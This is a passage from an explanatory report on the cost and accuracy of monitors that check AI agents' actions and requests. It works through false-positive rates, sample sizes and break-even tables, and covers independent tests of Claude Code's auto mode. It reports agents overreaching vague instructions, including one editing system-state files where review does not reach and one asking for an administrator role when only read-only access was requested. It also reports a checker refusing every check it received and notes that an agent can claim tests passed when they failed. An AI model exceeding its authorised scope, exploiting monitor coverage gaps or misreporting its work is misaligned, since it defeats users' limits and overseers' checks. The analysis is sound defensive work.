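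The problem was much worse for two of the monitors. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, but on attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page, the lowest rates these monitors could reach at any threshold were 63 and 86 per cent. The harmless transcripts in this part of the test also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored. Both monitors judged the whole conversation rather than the agent's actions, so they probably reacted to the attack whether or not it worked. One of them had an AUC of 0.96 on the attacks split into steps but only 0.52 on the planted instructions. When the researchers had it rate only the agent's actions, its AUC on the planted instructions rose to 0.985.

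Asking the model for several ratings and averaging them gives a finer scale. Five ratings from 1 to 10 can produce 46 different averages. But this helps only if the ratings vary, and a legitimate request that gets a 10 every time will stay at the top. An operator can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", which can take far more values, or have a second model compare the tied requests.

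The operator also has to choose the threshold on one set of requests and test it on another. Pramod and colleagues mostly chose thresholds using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false alarms. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts, one model's monitors did worse on attacks split into steps, and the share they flagged at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

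### How many requests a test needs

A very low false-positive rate takes a large sample to confirm. If the true rate is f, the chance that a monitor raises no false alarms on n legitimate requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below f, the operator needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which works out at roughly

n = 3 / f

The example company needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.016 per cent for one alert in ten to be true. To show that its monitor's rate is below this, the operator needs to test it on about 18,750 legitimate requests (3 / 0.00016) without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the test needs about 29,600 requests, and if there are two, about 39,300.

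A good monitor can easily fail the smallest version of this test. A monitor whose true rate of false alarms is 0.008 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of raising none in 18,750 requests. An operator that wants a fair test should therefore plan for a sample several times larger.

Most published tests are too small to establish very low false-positive rates. Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4 per cent false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. But even if the classifier had blocked none of those actions, the test would have shown only that the rate was below 0.03 per cent. For attacks split into steps, Pramod and colleagues measured false alarms on about 525 harmless transcripts. With a set that size, even a monitor that raised no false alarms could be shown only to have a rate below about 0.6 per cent.

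Collecting legitimate requests is easy, since the example company's agents send 18,750 in less than five hours. Reviewers only have to read the ones the monitor flags, to check whether any are actually manipulative. But requests from the same session resemble each other, so if one odd project causes 30 false alarms, the operator learns little more from all 30 than from the first. Taking one request from each session would avoid this, and at 5,000 sessions a day, collecting 18,750 requests would take about four days. Spreading the sample over several weeks would also include more kinds of work.

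Measuring recall takes fewer cases, but they are much harder to get. If the monitor catches 124 of 138 manipulative requests, or 90 per cent, its true recall is probably between 84 and 94 per cent. At two manipulative requests a day, 138 would take ten weeks to arrive, and the operator would have to find every one, including those the monitor missed. In practice, most will have to be planted. The operator also needs a separate sample for each kind of manipulation, because a monitor that catches every bribe but misses every omission can still have good average recall.

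Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for much rarer events. After finding the incident that its July scan had missed, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. This first stage passed 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, to Claude for a closer look. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them at ten minutes each. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

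The search found all four cases, which is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test of recall. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, finding all four would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the search catches more than 47 per cent of them. Planting a few dozen invented incidents among the transcripts would have been a better test of what the search might have missed.

The number of alerts doesn't measure how well a monitor works either. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of the payroll company Gusto's auto mode sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. It takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 legitimate actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto's figure could therefore consist entirely of wrong blocks. Someone has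 to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

### The stress test of auto mode

Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of real overreaching actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found that it missed 81 per cent, with a plausible range of 74 to 87 per cent.

They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the limits vague. The tasks involved cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up old files and code branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete stale files from a range of support tickets without saying whose files it may delete. They had fixed the correct answer for each task in advance and compared it with 253 actions in which the agent changed something.

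The classifier never checked 36.8 per cent of those actions, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for a clean-up, it often achieved the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the overreaching actions in this group of tasks.

Closing that gap would not have been enough, because the classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the overreaching actions among the 160 actions it examined. Together, the two miss rates imply that out of every 100 overreaching actions, about 36 skipped the classifier, 45 were approved by it, and 19 were blocked. The classifier blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate actions it examined and 29.7 per cent of the overreaching ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

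Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks are very different. In Anthropic's test, a person had already recognised each of the 52 actions as wrong, whereas in the stress test an action could be wrong because it broke a limit that nobody had mentioned. The 17 per cent is a better guide to conspicuous mistakes in ordinary work, and the 81 per cent shows what can happen when instructions are vague. Neither figure measures how often a monitor misses manipulation. Agents often ask people for help because their instructions are vague, so an operator should test its request monitor on cases with vague instructions as well as on conspicuous mistakes.

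A later version did somewhat better, though it is hard to say by how much. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer models. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions (54 per cent) and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37 per cent). They counted only actions that reached the classifier, so the 54 per cent should be compared with the earlier 70.3 per cent, not the 81 per cent. With only 24 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33 to 74 per cent. The classifier's answers also changed when the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, with 10 misses the first time and 16 the second.

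The gap in coverage remained in October. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested version 2.1.288 and found that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skipped the classifier. Gaps in a request monitor's coverage lower its recall in the same way. If only 64 per cent of manipulative requests pass through the monitor and it catches 89 per cent of those, its overall recall is 57 per cent, which is the figure the operator should report.

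Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Qwen Code. Codex's checker missed 93 per cent of overreaching actions and Qwen Code's missed 80 per cent, mainly because they lacked information. Of the 143 overreaching actions by the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checkers could not have found the rule by reading more carefully.

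Measuring only recall can make a faulty monitor look like an improvement. When the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's usual checking model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

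False-positive rates don't carry over well between tests either. Claude Code's classifier blocked about 12 per cent of actions on legitimate banking and office-chat tasks that contained planted instructions, compared with 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's own traffic. An operator that uses the lower figure for its own agents could badly underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

METR has assessed Anthropic's safeguards more broadly. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in an internal risk report that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment,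 and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review also covered the company's monitoring as a whole, not any check on requests to people. Still, the reviewers had seen evidence that outsiders had not, and it made them less confident. Operators therefore have good reason to test a bought monitor on their own agents, even when the developer's figures look good. Apollo Research's exercise with auto mode, which inserted synthetic attacks into real sessions, shows one way to do this.

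### What a monitor costs in three settings

Whether a monitor is worth running depends on where the operator uses it. The table compares a marketplace where agents hire people, the example company's ordinary requests, and a small stream of high-stakes requests, such as requests to release customers' records. All the inputs are assumptions. The marketplace's base rate is close to the 12 per cent of RentAHuman tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar put in their six classes of abuse. This rate covers all abusive posts, not just manipulative ones.

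| | Task marketplace | Routine requests | High-stakes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Base rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Cost of a review | $5 | $5 | $50 |
| True alerts a day | 80 | 1.8 | 0.018 |
| False alerts a day | 3.6 | 400 | 10 |
| Precision | 96% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
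| Cost of reviews per catch | $5 | $1,130 | $28,000 |
| Harm at which it breaks even | $10 | $2,260 | $56,000 |

A $5 review takes a reviewer ten minutes. A $50 review is a longer check by a specialist, who may have to phone the people the agent mentions. As in the earlier examples, reviewing a true alert has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so the break-even harm is twice the cost per catch. If every such review prevented the harm, the break-even harm would halve. The costs exclude building and running the monitor, and any harm from agents that stop asking.

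**The marketplace.** Monitoring is easy to justify here, because it pays for itself if each abusive post it stops would have done about $10 of harm. The marketplace could also skip the reviewers and refuse every flagged post automatically. This would stop 80 abusive posts a day and wrongly refuse about four honest ones, whose posters could be offered an appeal. The recall is the most uncertain figure, because nobody has tested rules for such posts on new tasks, and posters may change their wording once the refusals start.

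**Routine requests.** Reviewers face about 225 false alerts for each catch, and the company needs a team of 12 instead of five to read them all. Reviewing is still worthwhile if each successful manipulation does $10,000 of harm. But if each alert also costs the user $15 in lost time, the break-even harm rises from $2,260 to about $9,000, which leaves little margin. Using a language model to read every request, at one cent each, would add $1,000 a day to the $2,000 spent on reviews, unless cheap rules let most of the routine requests through first.

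Reducing the false-positive rate is the surest way to improve this case. If the rate were 0.016 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the company would review about 18 alerts a day, a catch would cost $50, and the monitor would break even at $100 of harm.

**High-stakes requests.** This monitor has the highest false-positive rate and the lowest precision of the three, but it raises only ten alerts a day because there are so few requests. Reviewing them costs about $500 a day and produces one catch about every 56 days, which is well worth the money if a successful manipulation costs the company $1 million. Having specialists read all 200 requests would cost $10,000 a day. The additional $9,500 a day would produce one more catch every 500 days, at about $4.7 million each, so it would be worth spending only to prevent harms of more than about $9.5 million.

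Reviewers will read more than 550 false alerts between one real case and the next. There is a 37 per cent chance that they will catch nothing in the first 56 days, so a manager could easily conclude that the monitor doesn't work. Planted requests would give the manager something to measure in the meantime.

All of this depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. The next table shows each monitor's break-even harm if the base rate is ten times lower or higher than assumed.

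| | Ten times lower | As assumed | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task marketplace | $15 | $10 | Not possible |
| Routine requests | $22,500 | $2,260 | $235 |
| High-stakes requests | $556,000 | $56,000 | $5,700 |

A lower base rate would hardly matter for the marketplace, since most alerts would still be true. A rate ten times higher is impossible there, because every post would be abusive. In the other two settings, nearly all the money goes on false alerts, so a tenfold fall in the base rate would make each catch about ten times more expensive. The monitor for routine requests would then lose money with $10,000 of harm at stake. The monitor for high-stakes requests would still be worthwhile with $1 million at stake, but it would have roughly an even chance of catching nothing in a year.

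This gives an operator a reason to start with the high-stakes requests. Reviewing them takes few people, and monitoring them is still worth the money if the monitor is fairly inaccurate or the base rate is much lower than expected.

### Giving agents fewer powers to ask for

An operator can also keep some manipulative requests from succeeding by deciding in advance what the agent can't have. An agent that updates a marketing website has no need for customers' records, so the operator can refuse every request for them without judging whether the reasons are honest. This produces no alerts and needs no reviewers, but some honest requests will fail too.

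If one in 10,000 high-stakes requests is manipulative and $1 million is at stake, each request carries an expected harm of $100 without monitoring. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the manipulative requests and reviews prevent half of those harms, which reduces the expected harm to $55. Reviews cost $2.50 per request, bringing the total to $57.50. Monitoring is the better choice if an honest request is worth more than $57.50 to the company; otherwise, the company should forbid such requests.

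For routine requests, with $10,000 at stake, the same calculation gives 20 cents without a monitor and 13 cents with one. An honest request that saves an engineer a minute is worth more than that, so forbidding routine requests would rarely be worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that a refused agent gives up or asks a person to do the job. If the agent finds another way to get the records, the company loses both the honest requests and the chance to examine the dishonest ones. The company therefore has to combine the refusal with a technical limit on what the agent can access.

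Yang and colleagues tested a milder approach by telling agents exactly where their powers ended. They added one sentence to each request, saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the test environment that belonged to the user and to one component of the software. They then showed the checkers the same actions as before.

| | Overreach missed, before | After | Legitimate actions blocked, before | After |
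|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A single change rarely reduces both kinds of error, because a stricter threshold normally reduces one and increases the other. The three agents also behaved better when they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, attempting no overreaching actions in 384 runs. Claude Code completed 94 per cent of the tasks correctly, up from 25 per cent.

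Clear limits also made other evidence more useful. In a common test with several models, giving the checker the results from the agent's tools cut misses from 9 to 2 per cent when the limits were clear, but did not reduce them when the limits were vague. An operator that gives its monitor the agent's log should therefore include a statement of what the agent is allowed to do. If this reduced the false-positive rate for high-stakes requests from 5 to 1 per cent, the cost per catch would fall from $28,000 to about $5,600.

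These results are probably close to the best case. The researchers took the limits from the correct answers, so these limits were complete and accurate, whereas a real user may forget one or get it wrong. The agents also had no hostile goal, and an agent trying to deceive people might ignore a sentence in its instructions. Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that a checker will enforce it, either. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

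Technical limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent's tools to an isolated environment, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People tend to loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let it run any command, and another 43 per cent had a rule nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program.

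Agents can also ask for more than they need. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. A company could prevent this without a classifier by making the administrator role unavailable to agents.

Some requests must be allowed however tightly a company limits its agents. If it wants people to check the agents' work, it must let the agents submit that work for approval. Even an agent with access only to its own project can say that the tests passed when they failed.
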